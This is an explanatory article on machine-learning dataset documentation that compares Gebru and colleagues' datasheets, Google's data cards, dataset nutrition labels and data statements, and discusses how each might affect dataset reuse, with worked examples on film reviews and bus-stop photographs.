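# Data cards and datasheets for datasets: templates, authoring forms and their effect on reuse

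## Why does a dataset need documentation, and what would better reuse mean?

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples that researchers use to train a program to do a task or to test how well it does it. Many datasets pair each input with the desired output, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it, or a film review with a positive or negative label. Dataset documentation is any text or metadata (data about the data, such as its size, licence and fields) that explains a dataset to people who did not make it. Datasheets and data cards are two structured forms of documentation. Their designers hope that readers can learn from them where the data came from, what it contains and what it is fit for, without asking the dataset's makers.

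According to Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, making a dataset can involve data collectors, annotators (who attach the labels) and developers, and often database, legal and licensing teams. All of them are producers, as are the people who write and maintain the documentation. Readers are the people who use the documentation to choose, review or use the dataset.

Reuse means use by anyone other than the producers, and it is common in machine learning. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) tracked the use of datasets in research papers from 2015 to 2020. They found that in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets built for a different task. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, began as a test of recognising and locating objects, and researchers now regularly use it to test programs that generate images. Reuse is also common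 in research on student data, where 116 of the 172 open datasets counted in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) came from an earlier publication.

On 3 February 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people publish models and datasets, had 810,087 dataset repositories (Wang, Wei and colleagues, *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, 2026). By 12 May it had a million (AI World, *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform*, 2026). Few people who download one of these datasets will ever speak to its producers.

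### Facts missing from the files

Someone new to a dataset can open the files, count the rows and plot the values, and still miss much of what matters. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) emphasizes information that shapes the data but "cannot be inferred from the dataset directly".

Consent is the clearest example of something users can't learn from the data alone. A photograph of a face looks the same whether the person signed a consent form or a program copied the image from a website. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) therefore ask dataset producers in *Datasheets for Datasets* whether people agreed to the collection and use of their data, what exact wording they agreed to, and whether they can still withdraw consent.

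Labelling instructions are lost just as easily. Suppose one team tells its annotators to mark every message with a swear word as abusive, and another tells them to mark only messages aimed at a person. Both teams end up with a column of ones and zeros that doesn't show which rule they used. Some labels also record decisions that were made without machine learning in mind. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed a practitioner in India who was training models on insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims. The practitioner estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of those decisions were wrong, and said there was no way to go back and correct them.

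The reasons for excluding data are hard to recover because the excluded rows are gone. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the data is a sample, what larger set it came from, and why any values are missing. An empty income field could mean that the person refused to answer or that the producers deleted the answer for privacy, and an analyst should treat the two cases differently.

A dataset can also become separated from its history. Researchers have used the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset thousands of times as a toy classification exercise. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey, draws on the work of historian Joanna Radin to describe where the data came from. The people recorded in it, who call themselves the Akimel O'odham, had long been the subject of intense medical research because diabetes was so common among them, a result of displacement and colonisation. The research did not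 significantly reduce their rates of diabetes or obesity. People may disagree about whether this history should change how the dataset is used, but a student who has only the columns of numbers can't consider the question.

Several kinds of document could hold such facts, and their names are easy to confuse. A README is a text file at the top level of a repository, and its author decides what to include. A data dictionary gives each field's name, meaning, unit and permitted values. A datasheet answers a fixed list of questions that Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. A data card, Google's format, arranges summaries of a dataset from overview to detail. A model card describes a trained model rather than a dataset, including the model's intended uses and limitations.

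Hugging Face's terminology adds some confusion. Its "dataset card" is the README page of a dataset (*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, 2024) and has no connection with Google's format. But McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), who designed the platform's early template, called it a "data card" in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models for Natural Language Processing and Generation*.

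### What practitioners say poor records cost them

Sambasivan and colleagues offer some evidence on what happens when these facts are missing. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 the United States and 14 East or West African countries. The researchers call a problem in the data a "data cascade" when its effects compound later, often unnoticed for a long time, until a model fails or a team has to start again. Ninety-two per cent of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3 per cent reported two or more.

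Poor documentation across organisations was the least common of the four triggers that the researchers identified, coming up with 20.8 per cent of interviewees (11 people). Trouble with the physical world, such as weather shifting a traffic camera, came up with 54.7 per cent, too little knowledge of the field of application with 43.4 per cent, and conflicting incentives with 32.1 per cent. Documentation troubles were more frequent among African interviewees than others, but the African figure is based on only five people, so the comparison is weak evidence.

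A robotics developer in the United States lost four months of medical data because metadata was missing and collaborators had changed the field layout without understanding the context. A clean-energy developer had to guess the timestamps of a power plant's readings, which turned out not to line up with the satellite images. Someone working on criminal justice in India rejected whole sets of possibly relevant data because information about them was missing. Teams tended to discover such problems while looking through records by hand, often by chance.

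In a contrasting case, two aquaculture practitioners had a rare opportunity to collect data in Nordic waters, so they wrote a plan in advance and took ample field notes. When a fault turned up later, a note recording the time of a lunch break helped them diagnose it, which saved a large part of the dataset.

The percentages are shares of interviewees who mentioned a problem, not estimates of how often poor documentation ruins AI projects. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and did not inspect their projects. Many of the documentation failures also arose between partners on a live project, who could in principle have asked each other for the missing information. A stranger who downloads a dataset usually can't ask its creators, so missing records are probably a bigger problem for public reuse, though the interviews did not measure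 this. The lunch break example is a good argument for keeping records but a weaker one for templates, because a template probably wouldn't include a question about lunch breaks.

### Three ways documentation might help

Designers of documentation tools agree that documentation is good for transparency but disagree about how it helps. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 publications, sorts their views into three groups: documentation makes producers reflect, lets readers scrutinise the data, or repairs badly kept data collections. These mechanisms are separate, so testing each one requires different evidence.

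On the reflection view, documentation helps because producers have to answer the questions. Gebru and colleagues want producers to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they think about consent while they can still ask for it. They oppose automating the process because a producer who doesn't have to think about an answer has no reason to change the plan. If they are right, working through the questions should change the dataset itself, for instance through a better sampling plan or clearer instructions to annotators. To test this, a researcher would have to compare the producers' decisions with those of similar teams who never saw the questions. The benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the finished datasheet, but a datasheet written after release comes too late to improve that release.

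When documentation is meant to support scrutiny, its value depends on what it helps readers notice. Holland and colleagues, who designed a "nutrition label" for datasets, expected a specialist to scan it for missing values, summary statistics and suspicious correlations, and then either improve the dataset or discard it. If documentation helps, readers who have it should notice more faults, or notice them faster, than readers who have only the files. An experimenter can test this by giving two groups the same data and only one group the documentation. Readers can benefit even if the producers learned nothing from writing the document, provided that the answers are true and up to date. Documentation that lags behind changes in a dataset could leave readers worse off than no documentation, and McMillan-Major and colleagues warn that it can cause harm because people make decisions based on wrong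 information.

Repair concerns whole collections of datasets. Hutchinson and colleagues, whose work the review covers, described datasets as poorly maintained and opaque in their origins, with nobody accountable for them. They proposed slow, deliberate documentation at every stage of a dataset's life. Most tools in this group aim to be quicker. Halevy and colleagues, for example, built a system that runs in the background and uses metadata and users' comments to organise datasets held in different kinds of storage. The measure of success for repair is the state of the catalogue: how many entries have a known owner, licence and version, how many are unrecognised duplicates, and how long it takes to trace an entry to its source.

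A tool can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. Software that drafts a thousand missing cards overnight might greatly improve a catalogue while removing the reflection that Gebru and colleagues care about most. Counting completed sections helps a researcher measure repair but reveals almost nothing about reflection. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that designers seldom supported their initial proposals with evidence for the effects they intended.

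### Four outcomes of reuse

"Better reuse" is as vague as "transparency". It covers at least four outcomes: people find a dataset, choose a suitable one, use it within its limits, and use it more often.

Researchers have to find a dataset before they can reuse it. Someone who needs recorded speech in Yoruba will search by language, task and licence, so short machine-readable entries probably matter more at this stage than paragraphs of rationale. The natural measures of findability are whether the dataset turns up in a search and how long the search takes.

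Choosing a dataset means judging whether it suits a purpose, and the right choice is often to reject it. Documentation that leads a reader to reject an unsuitable dataset has succeeded, even though the dataset gains no user. Good choices are therefore hard to observe from outside. A study of them needs a stated purpose, some candidate datasets, and an independent judgement of which ones suit that purpose.

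Use within limits concerns what people do with a dataset after choosing it. The clean-energy developer with the mismatched timestamps had also first trained a model on satellite images of the north-eastern United States, but could not apply it at the intended site because the terrain, cloud and pollution were different. Limits can also be legal, as when a licence forbids commercial use. Measuring this outcome requires comparing each use with the conditions that the producers set. Koch and colleagues found that most papers borrowed datasets from other tasks. Such borrowing may or may not overstep those conditions, so counting how often it happens does not measure use within limits.

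Frequency of use is by far the easiest outcome to count, though only roughly. The survey *LAND* (2026), which covers 423 datasets for neuromorphic computing (computing modelled on the nervous system), uses citations as a proxy because there are few direct ways to measure use. This works only for the 386 datasets that came with an academic paper to cite. Download counts don't distinguish a download that leads to a product from one that is never used. Wang and colleagues found that downloads, likes and technical reuse capture different things for models, and there is little reason to expect datasets to differ.

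The counts are also extremely uneven. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) reports that in 2024, 83 per cent of datasets on Hugging Face and 87 per cent of those on Zenodo, a research repository, had fewer than a hundred downloads. Koch and colleagues measured the same unevenness in papers with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 when they all use a single one. By 2020, the median across tasks was 0.60. Recognised quality does not guarantee popularity. Among the datasets in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, two winners of a dataset prize had six uses each, and a third winner had one.

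A data card can improve how a dataset is used while reducing the number of teams that use it. Suppose a hospital publishes recordings of coughs, labelled for pneumonia, and 100 teams build on them. Sixty teams study adult hospital patients, and the other forty are making phone apps for children. The hospital then adds a data card that states near the top that every recording comes from an adult inpatient. Thirty of the app teams read it and look for other data. The number of teams falls from 100 to 70, but the share working within the dataset's limits rises from 60 per cent to 86 per cent. Someone who judged the card only by the number of users would conclude that it had done harm.

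## What does a datasheet ask?

Gebru and colleagues circulated their first list of datasheet questions on 23 March 2018, revised it over about two years, and published the finished version in 2021. It has 50 questions in seven groups, each ending with a space for other comments. Dataset producers answer mostly in prose.

### From capacitors to datasets

The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The 2018 draft used the example of a capacitor, whose datasheet gives the temperature range it tolerates, a drawing of its dimensions and pins, and a graph of how its capacitance changes over 1,000 hours. An engineer can check these against a circuit's requirements before buying the part.

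The analogy is imperfect because a component's datasheet consists largely of measurements that anyone with the right equipment can repeat, while much of a dataset's datasheet is testimony about what people did and why. The incentives also differ, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledged in the draft. A seller may be liable if a component fails in a use the seller didn't rule out, and no builder would buy a component without a datasheet. Harm done by a model is harder to trace to its data, and people were already training models on datasets whose limitations they didn't understand.

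Gebru and colleagues tested their questions by writing datasheets for two popular datasets: Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, and a set of film reviews gathered by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee. They found gaps, repetition and unclear wording. They then gave revised questions to product teams at two large American technology companies and observed where the questions failed. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policymakers sent comments, and a team of lawyers reviewed the questions.

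After working with the product teams, the authors reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and added a group about uses. They also broke up a group on legal and ethical considerations, which had come at the end of the draft. Teams were more likely to answer those questions when each one appeared alongside the stage of work it concerned. (This is an observation from practice, and the authors give no response rates.)

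In the draft, producers had to state whether their dataset complied with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Following the lawyers' advice, the final list instead has questions about facts relevant to compliance, such as whether anyone could identify individuals from the data and whether there are limits on how long the producers may keep it. An engineer can answer these without giving a legal opinion.

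### The seven groups

The groups roughly follow the life of a dataset. The table shows how many questions each group contains, not counting the spaces for comments, and when Gebru and colleagues want producers to answer them.

| Group | Questions | When producers should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | No stage given |
| Composition | 15 | After collecting the data, having read the questions beforehand |
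| Collection process | 11 | After collecting the data, having read the questions beforehand |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | After this work, having read the questions beforehand |
| Uses | 5 | No stage given |
| Distribution | 6 | Before sharing the dataset, even within the organisation |
| Maintenance | 7 | Before sharing the dataset, even within the organisation |

Producers can skip questions that don't apply. Nine of the 50 concern only data about people, which "Datasheets for Datasets" defines broadly enough to include any text that a person wrote.

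**Motivation.** The first question is "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and another is "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" *Datasheets for Datasets* doesn't specify when to answer this group, but the planning stage makes most sense, because a purpose written down after the results are in may be a rationalisation. The answers help readers decide whether the original purpose is close enough to their own, and whether to look for signs of a sponsor's influence.

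**Composition** is the longest group of questions. It includes "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" and a question about whether the data is a sample and, if so, how well it represents the larger set. A reader can use the answers to judge whether the data covers the people or situations that matter to them. Producers also say whether they recommend a particular split into training and test data, which a researcher needs to know to compare results with published ones, and whether the dataset depends on outside material. A dataset of links to social media posts shrinks as people delete their posts, so a reader who wants to repeat an experiment in five years should check for an archived copy.

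**Collection process.** Producers have to say when the data was collected and whether the content dates from the same period, since a recent web crawl can gather old news. Other questions cover instruments, sampling, consent and ethical review. With these answers, readers can decide whether to trust the method, and someone who can't get access to the data may be able to build a similar dataset. Producers may not have all the answers. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out that the question about who collected the data and how much they were paid assumes easy access to institutional policies or personnel records.

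**Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling.** Producers describe what they did to the data and say whether they kept the raw version. Readers then have to decide whether the processed data still contains what their task needs. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text converted to a "bag of words", which records the words in a document but not their order. Someone studying word order couldn't use such a dataset unless the producers had saved the original text.

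**Uses.** "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" is probably the most useful question for someone choosing a dataset. Producers also list what people have already done with the data and what else it might suit. They should ideally answer these questions before release, so that warnings reach the first users, and update the answers as new uses appear. "Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that producers can't foresee every use, so a reader shouldn't take the absence of a warning as approval.

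**Distribution.** These questions cover how and when the producers will release the data, under what licence, and whether third parties or export controls restrict it. The answers tell a reader whether they may legally use the data for a given purpose.

**Maintenance.** Two of the questions are whether there is an erratum and whether the producers will continue to support older versions. The answers should matter more to a team planning to rely on a dataset for years than to someone writing a single paper. Gebru and colleagues recommend issuing an updated datasheet with each new version if changes are infrequent, but acknowledge that datasets that change constantly may pose problems.

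### A datasheet for film reviews

The second version of Pang and Lee's dataset contains 2,000 film reviews, each with a positive or negative label. Gebru and colleagues, who did not help create the dataset, compiled its datasheet from the published paper, the dataset's web page and its README files.

The answers on preprocessing contain the most useful information. Pang and Lee took the reviews from an internet newsgroup and used software to find the star rating in each one. On a five-star scale, they counted four stars or more as positive and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, they counted three or more as positive and one or fewer as negative. They discarded reviews with ratings in between, along with any whose rating the software couldn't find. They then deleted the ratings from the text so that a program would have to classify each review by its words.

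The dataset contains no lukewarm reviews, which are harder to classify, so a program that labels 90 per cent of the dataset's reviews correctly would probably do worse on reviews in general. Someone with only the files would see a list of positive and negative reviews and might expect the program to do just as well elsewhere. They might also reasonably conclude that critics either love films or hate them.

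The datasheet also lists smaller problems. The software sometimes missed half stars, which affected the labelling of negative reviews. The critics presumably knew their posts were public, but nobody told them the posts would go into a dataset. The dataset includes at most 20 reviews per author for each label, so a few prolific critics couldn't dominate it. The "Uses" section contains a warning against relying on systems trained on the reviews for consequential decisions about people without further checks.

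The gaps are concentrated in the collection questions. Of the six that apply to every dataset, four have the answer "unknown": how the collection procedure worked and whether anyone validated it, who did the collecting and for what pay, when they did it, and whether there was an ethical review. Gebru and colleagues chose this dataset and their other example largely because the documentation was exemplary, so someone writing a datasheet for a typical older dataset should expect to find less information.

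Some missing answers can be recovered later. Labeled Faces in the Wild was released in 2007 without information on the age, gender or race of the people in the photographs. Other researchers later had crowd workers estimate these from the images, which gave figures of 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent white. Whether an ethics board had reviewed the project could not be determined from the images, and that answer remains "unknown".

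*MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, allows for such gaps. It is written for experts to fill in, on the assumption that they know little about how the data was collected or preprocessed. It cuts the questions on distribution to two, about licences and the date of first release. It also removes the questions on whether older versions will stay available and whether others can contribute, since an outside expert can't make promises on behalf of the dataset's owners.

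### Nutrition labels and data statements

Two other formats date from the same year as the first datasheet. One of them, presented in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland et al., 2018), has seven modules. People have to write the modules on metadata, provenance (the source of the data, its authors' contact details and its version history) and the meaning of each column. Ideally, software can produce others, including summary statistics and pair plots, which show how two variables are distributed and whether they rise and fall together.

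One module of the label compares a variable in the dataset with outside data that the designers treat as "ground truth", such as a census. Suppose a bank publishes its past lending decisions with applicants' postcodes but not their race. In a datasheet, the bank could truthfully write that the data doesn't identify anyone's race. The label could show that the bank refused more loans in postcodes where, according to the census, more of the residents were Black. A reader could then see that a model might discriminate by race without receiving it as an input. The comparison is only as reliable as the census. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues note that the label's designers proposed making labels for the ground-truth datasets too.

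Computed statistics would help much less with the film reviews. They would show how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, but not that Pang and Lee had discarded the lukewarm ones. The formats have since become more similar, and a later release of the label includes some of the datasheet questions.

Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, are for language datasets. Producers describe the variety of language, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the speakers themselves, including their age, gender, ethnicity and first language. Producers also describe the annotators in similar terms. A datasheet also has questions about subpopulations in the data and about who collected it, but none about the annotators' own backgrounds.

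This information matters when labels depend on judgement. Annotators who don't know a dialect may mistake its everyday words for insults, and a program trained on their labels will make the same mistake. The film reviews had no annotators, because the labels came from the critics' own star ratings, but a data statement would still have added information about the critics. The datasheet gives the maximum number of reviews per critic but almost nothing about who the critics were, so a reader can't tell whether the data would suit a study of how older people write about films. Gebru and colleagues see no conflict between the formats and suggest that producers of language data include Bender and Friedman's questions in their datasheets.

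### Too long to read, too varied to compare

The main objection to datasheets is that long answers in free text are slow to read and hard to compare. The film-review datasheet is four pages long, and the one for Labeled Faces in the Wild is six. Someone choosing between ten datasets could easily have 50 pages to read. The level of detail would also vary, since one team might describe its sampling in a sentence and another in half a page. Datasheets are therefore poorly suited to the quick scan Holland and colleagues had in mind. The reading time might still be worthwhile if datasheets helped people notice problems, which Karen Boyd later tested in an experiment.

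Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, observes that datasheets have no questions specifically about attacks, such as "poisoning", in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Appel would add four questions: whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target, what protective measures the producers took during preprocessing, whether there is a list of known attacks, and whether there will be security updates. These questions seem reasonable for a popular public dataset, but Appel concedes that the answers could help attackers, and that producers may lack the information and so give false or incomplete answers. Nobody has yet shown that the extra questions make systems safer. Appel suggests testing this by attacking systems documented with and without them and comparing how often the attacks succeed.

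A scorecard in *AI Data Development* (2025) makes datasheets easier to compare by turning the answers into numbers. A clearly stated purpose scores 1, a vague one 0 and a missing one −1, and a similar scale covers whether the producers identify the research gap their dataset fills. However, a clear purpose scores 1 even if it is nothing like the reader's. The film reviews would score well on this criterion even for someone who needed lukewarm reviews, which they don't include. Scores like these are more useful for finding neglected documentation than for choosing a dataset.

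Gebru and colleagues respond to complaints about the format by saying that the questions are a starting point. They expect datasheets to vary with the field and the organisation, and note that some questions suit academics releasing data to the public better than companies building datasets for internal use. They also prefer a partial datasheet to none. In the 2018 draft, they worried that organisations might hold back an imperfect datasheet until it was complete.

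This is a good answer to the complaint about length, because a team can drop whatever it doesn't need. But it makes datasheets harder to compare, since two teams that adapt the list separately may end up with few questions in common. To address this, the draft suggested that researchers in each field agree on a small number of critical attributes for their kind of data, while everyone answers a few universal questions, such as who paid for the collection and whether the data came from people. The published list doesn't identify a core set of questions.

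### Versions for particular fields

Researchers have since adapted datasheets for art, healthcare, energy, speech and other fields. The art version covers the social, legal, cultural and historical questions raised by turning artworks into data, and a speech form can include questions about accents and microphones. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that such specialised tools gave a clearer picture of how people would use them and met more specific needs, such as a field's own terminology. But they are less useful elsewhere, as designers of a healthcare version acknowledged, and datasets documented on different forms are harder to compare. If a hospital published recordings of patients describing their symptoms, it would sensibly record diagnoses on a healthcare form, but accents and background noise on a speech form. If it used the healthcare form, a researcher comparing its recordings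 with call centre recordings documented on a speech form might find matching answers only to the questions that both forms had kept from the original list.

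## How does a data card lead from summary to detail?

A data card is a form with short answers laid out on a grid, unlike a datasheet, which is mostly prose. Topics run down the page, and the answers on each topic run across it, from a tag or a few words on the left to a paragraph of explanation on the right. Pushkarna and colleagues, who designed the format at Google, wanted readers to be able to scan a card, read across on the topics that matter to them, and compare one card with another.

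### Readers who aren't experts

Pushkarna and colleagues divide a dataset's stakeholders into producers, readers, and users of products built with the data. Producers tended to picture the reader of a data card as an expert in the field with deep technical knowledge and experience of similar datasets, but the researchers found that few actual readers fit this description and some never open the dataset.

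Pushkarna and colleagues use "producers" for the people who build, label, maintain or host a dataset and for those whose answers or behaviour it records. The second use stretches the word, since the people recorded may have no say in the documentation.

Some readers use the dataset in products or research. Others, such as lawyers, policy experts and investigative journalists, make decisions about it without using it. Still others are professionals whose work suffers if the data changes or disappears.

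Product users encounter the dataset only through a model trained on it. The groups overlap. For example, someone who agrees to share voice recordings through a phone app is both a product user and a source of data.

Pushkarna and colleagues suggest writing data cards for readers who have access to technical expertise, even if they aren't experts. That would include a company lawyer who can ask an engineer what "bounding box" means, but probably not a passenger whose face appears in the data. The researchers recommend other kinds of explanation for product users, ideally inside the product.

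The designers also worried that when only one person in a meeting understands a dataset, that person in effect decides how to use it, and the others' objections may never come up. A card should therefore be clear to the least proficient reader while letting the others find more detail. Proficiency here means both ease with data and knowledge of the subject, and people often have only one of these. A statistician, for example, may be able to read any table in a card for an X-ray dataset but not know which missing diagnoses matter.

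### Blocks, rows and sections

The smallest unit of a data card is the block. In the blank template, a block has a title, a question, sometimes further instructions, and a space for the answer. Depending on the block, the answer can be a choice from a list, a number, a paragraph, a table, a chart, code or a link to a demonstration. Producers found that the ready-made choices and sample answers helped them judge how much detail to give. When they finish the card, they usually remove the question and keep the title and answer.

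The maintenance block of the template in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* has four choices, each with a definition: regularly updated, actively maintained, limited maintenance and deprecated. "Limited maintenance", for example, means that the producers will fix technical problems but won't update the data. These choices are more informative than a yes or no, since two teams could both say they maintain their datasets and mean different things. Google Research's *Assemble your Template* recommends replacing bare yes-or-no choices with explicit conditions for this reason.

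Some blocks also offer "unknown" as a choice. Participants in Pushkarna and colleagues' workshops said that known gaps mattered as much as known facts when they made decisions. They wanted to tell whether producers had withheld information or didn't have it, which they can't do if a producer ticks "unknown" in both cases.

Each row of a data card covers one theme, and its blocks become more detailed as the reader moves across. The maintenance row, for example, begins with the status, continues with the version number and release date, and ends with a summary of how the producers handle updates, errors and feedback. The order follows the reading direction of the card's language, so a card in Arabic would begin on the right. A block can span several columns if it needs the space. This arrangement follows Ben Shneiderman's principle for visualising information: "overview first, zoom-and-filter,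 details-on-demand".

Rows on the same subject form a section. The template on Google Research's website begins with a summary of at most 200 words, followed by 15 sections on subjects such as authorship, provenance, labelling and technical terms. Some sections are conditional, so a team that didn't take a sample can skip the one on sampling. The website now describes the 2022 Playbook as "one historical example" that may not reflect current approaches to data cards, so people starting a new card may want to use the template as a source of ideas rather than a standard.

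Producers can also choose the order of the sections. Pushkarna and colleagues reproduce two finished cards. The card for a dataset of photographs of people puts the general sections on motivation, collection and labelling before the fairness analysis, because readers need them to interpret the analysis. The card for a translation dataset presents all its sections as equally important.

### Telescopes, periscopes and microscopes

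To fill a row, the template's author breaks a theme down into questions at three levels of detail, named after optical instruments.

**Telescopes** are questions about characteristics that many datasets share, such as whether a dataset includes information about people. Producers answer yes or no, or choose from a list. The answers can serve as tags for filtering hundreds of cards in a catalogue. They also introduce the rest of the row to the reader and let producers skip irrelevant questions, such as those about people's ages when the data doesn't include people.

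**Periscopes** cover facts specific to the dataset, such as its size, its sources or the number of examples with each label. The answers are usually short descriptions, tables or charts. Software can often compute them, sometimes more accurately than a person could.

**Microscopes** are questions about the decisions, assumptions and policies behind the data. Producers answer them in longer prose, often with links to other documents. Software can't easily write these answers, because the reasons usually aren't in the files.

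*Optics*, Google Research's guide to the three levels, includes among its samples a set of questions for a data scientist interested in a dataset's structure. The telescope question is about the format, the periscope question is about how many features there are (a feature is a measured property, such as a person's height), and the microscope question is about which features are strongly correlated, why, and whether this was intentional. A program could find the correlations in seconds, but only the producers could say whether they meant to create them. A single question can therefore mix two levels, and a team that automates its card may have to split some questions.

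The line between periscopes and microscopes is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Pushkarna and colleagues' example of a periscope is whether producers collected each sensitive attribute intentionally. The answer is short and factual, but a program can't determine the producers' intentions from the data alone.

Telescopes are the easiest questions to answer but have relatively low utility, according to Pushkarna and colleagues. Periscopes are enough to judge quickly whether a dataset is relevant and suitable. Microscopes are the hardest to answer because producers have to put unwritten knowledge into words. The paper credits questions at these levels with helping readers and producers assess risks, plan how to reduce them, and find ways to build better datasets, but it doesn't explicitly rank microscopes as the most useful.

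These observations come from working with teams at one company and don't include measurements of how long each kind of answer took or how much it helped. But it's plausible that the hardest answers tend to be the most valuable, because readers can't work them out for themselves.

A card needs questions at all three levels. Google Research warns that a card with only telescopes would describe the obvious, one with only periscopes could become too technical without showing why the facts matter, and one with only microscopes could leave readers lost in details. Each new theme should therefore have at least three questions, though the balance between levels can vary. For instance, the name of an institution that funded a dataset needs less explanation than a decision to label people's gender.

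### One row for 2,000 photographs

Suppose a transport authority publishes 2,000 photographs, each of one person waiting at a bus stop. Developers can use them to train software that alerts drivers to waiting passengers. Annotators have labelled each person's apparent age group and whether a wheelchair, walking frame or cane is visible. The row on sensitive human attributes might look like this, with questions adapted from the paper's template.

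| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Which sensitive human attributes does the dataset include? | Age, disability, geography |
| Periscope | Did the producers collect each attribute intentionally, and how is it distributed? | Age group (intentional): under 18, 160 photographs; 18 to 64, 1,480; 65 or over, 260; unclear, 100. Visible mobility aid (intentional): yes, 120; no, 1,880. Location (unintentional): the name of the stop is legible in 700 photographs. |
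| Microscope | Why does the dataset include these attributes, and how might this affect its use? | Developers can use the mobility labels to check whether software overlooks people with wheelchairs, frames or canes. Annotators judged from the photographs alone, so the labels don't show who is disabled. To find enough examples, the team took 90 of the 120 photographs outside one rehabilitation clinic on two days. Nobody should use the labels to train software that identifies disabled people. |

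In a finished card, the three answers would appear from left to right.

A reader comparing forty datasets might filter the catalogue for "disability", find this one, and shortlist it on the left-hand answer alone. But the filter depends on which choices the producer was offered. The list in the 2022 paper includes disability, race, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, while the current list on Google Research's website includes none of them. A producer using the website's list would have to write "disability" under "others", and a catalogue that filters only by the fixed choices would miss the dataset.

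An engineer would look at the counts. Only 120 of the photographs, or 6 per cent, show a mobility aid. That may be too few to train software to detect people who use one, but it might be enough for a test. Suppose the engineer's program detects the person in 108 of the 120, or 90 per cent. With so few photographs, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 per cent. The engineer could spot a large gap in detection rates between people with and without mobility aids, but not a small one.

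Even this estimate is too optimistic, and the engineer would have to read the right-hand answer to learn why. Three-quarters of the relevant photographs come from two days outside one clinic. They probably show the same pavement and weather, and perhaps some of the same people, so they provide less information than 120 independent photographs would. A program that does well outside the clinic might still fail at a dark stop in the rain.

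An ethics reviewer would probably start with the right-hand answer, which gives the purpose of the labels and the warning about misuse. The reviewer might accept the purpose but worry about the photographs taken outside the clinic. Stop names are legible in 700 photographs, which could include some of these, and anyone who recognised a person in one might infer that the person was a patient. The reviewer could ask the team to blur the signs before release. The legible signs are described in the middle answer and the clinic is mentioned in the right-hand one, so someone who read only one of them wouldn't notice the risk.

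### The 31 themes

While writing cards with product and research teams, Pushkarna and colleagues identified 31 themes that they consider broad enough to describe any dataset. The themes fall roughly into five groups, although the researchers list them ungrouped.

Four themes cover who published a dataset and how to reach them, who paid for it, why its producers made it, and which applications they had in mind.

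Seven cover how the data was produced: the original sources, collection, cleaning and other processing, ratings, labels, checks on the data, and the rules for settling disagreements between annotators.

Another seven describe the contents. These are the type of data, a breakdown of its features, anything the producers collected but left out of the dataset or its documentation, typical and unusual examples, summary statistics, known patterns such as skews and correlations, and the human attributes the data represents.

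Six kinds of information would help someone use the data well: the dataset's risks and limitations, whether it is suitable for combining with other datasets, how models trained on it have performed, fairness evaluations, definitions of technical terms, and the background knowledge a user needs.

The remaining seven are about access and upkeep. Four cover who may have the data, how long people may keep it and when they must delete it, which laws and licences apply, and what technical systems it runs on. The other three cover updates, current maintenance status and differences between versions.

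Some of these themes, such as the glossary and the unusual examples, have no direct counterpart among the datasheet questions. The examples let a reader see what a record looks like without downloading anything, which is particularly useful when access is restricted. The template suggests making up a realistic record if the producers can't publish a real one.

Not every theme suits every dataset, and a theme's importance depends on the reader's task. In a survey of 191 employees at the company, the importance of themes varied with the employees' jobs and the type of data. A lawyer might read the themes on licences and deletion closely and ignore the summary statistics, while an engineer might do the opposite.

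### Following consent through a dataset's life

Some topics don't fit neatly into one section. Consent matters when producers write the form, when they collect the data, when they alter it, and when somebody else wants to use it. OFTEn, a planning tool that Pushkarna and colleagues designed for such topics, divides the life of a dataset into five stages:

- **Origins:** the producers decide what the dataset is for, where the data will come from and what rules will apply.
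- **Factuals:** they record what they actually collected, including statistics, missing values and departures from the plan.
- **Transformations:** they filter, clean, label or otherwise change the raw data.
- **Experience:** people test the dataset or use it in research and products, and discover its limitations.
- **n=1:** the producers give a concrete example, such as a typical record or an unusual one.

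The stages are the rows of a grid, and the columns are who, what, when, where and why. (The paper also mentions "how" as a prompt, but its consent grid has no column for it.) To cover a topic, a team tries to write a question for every cell. Here is the "experience" row for consent, with possible answers for the bus-stop photographs.

| Prompt | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Who may use the dataset under the terms of consent? | Universities and public transport bodies |
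| What | Which uses do the terms permit? | Training and testing software that detects waiting passengers |
| When | When must the producers ask for consent again? | Five years after the date of each photograph |
| Where | In which places do the terms permit use? | The European Union |
| Why | What could justify using the data without consent? | Nothing; the authority deletes a photograph if the person in it withdraws consent |

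An American company that makes advertising screens could see from this line that it may not use the photographs, because its type of organisation, location and purpose are all excluded.

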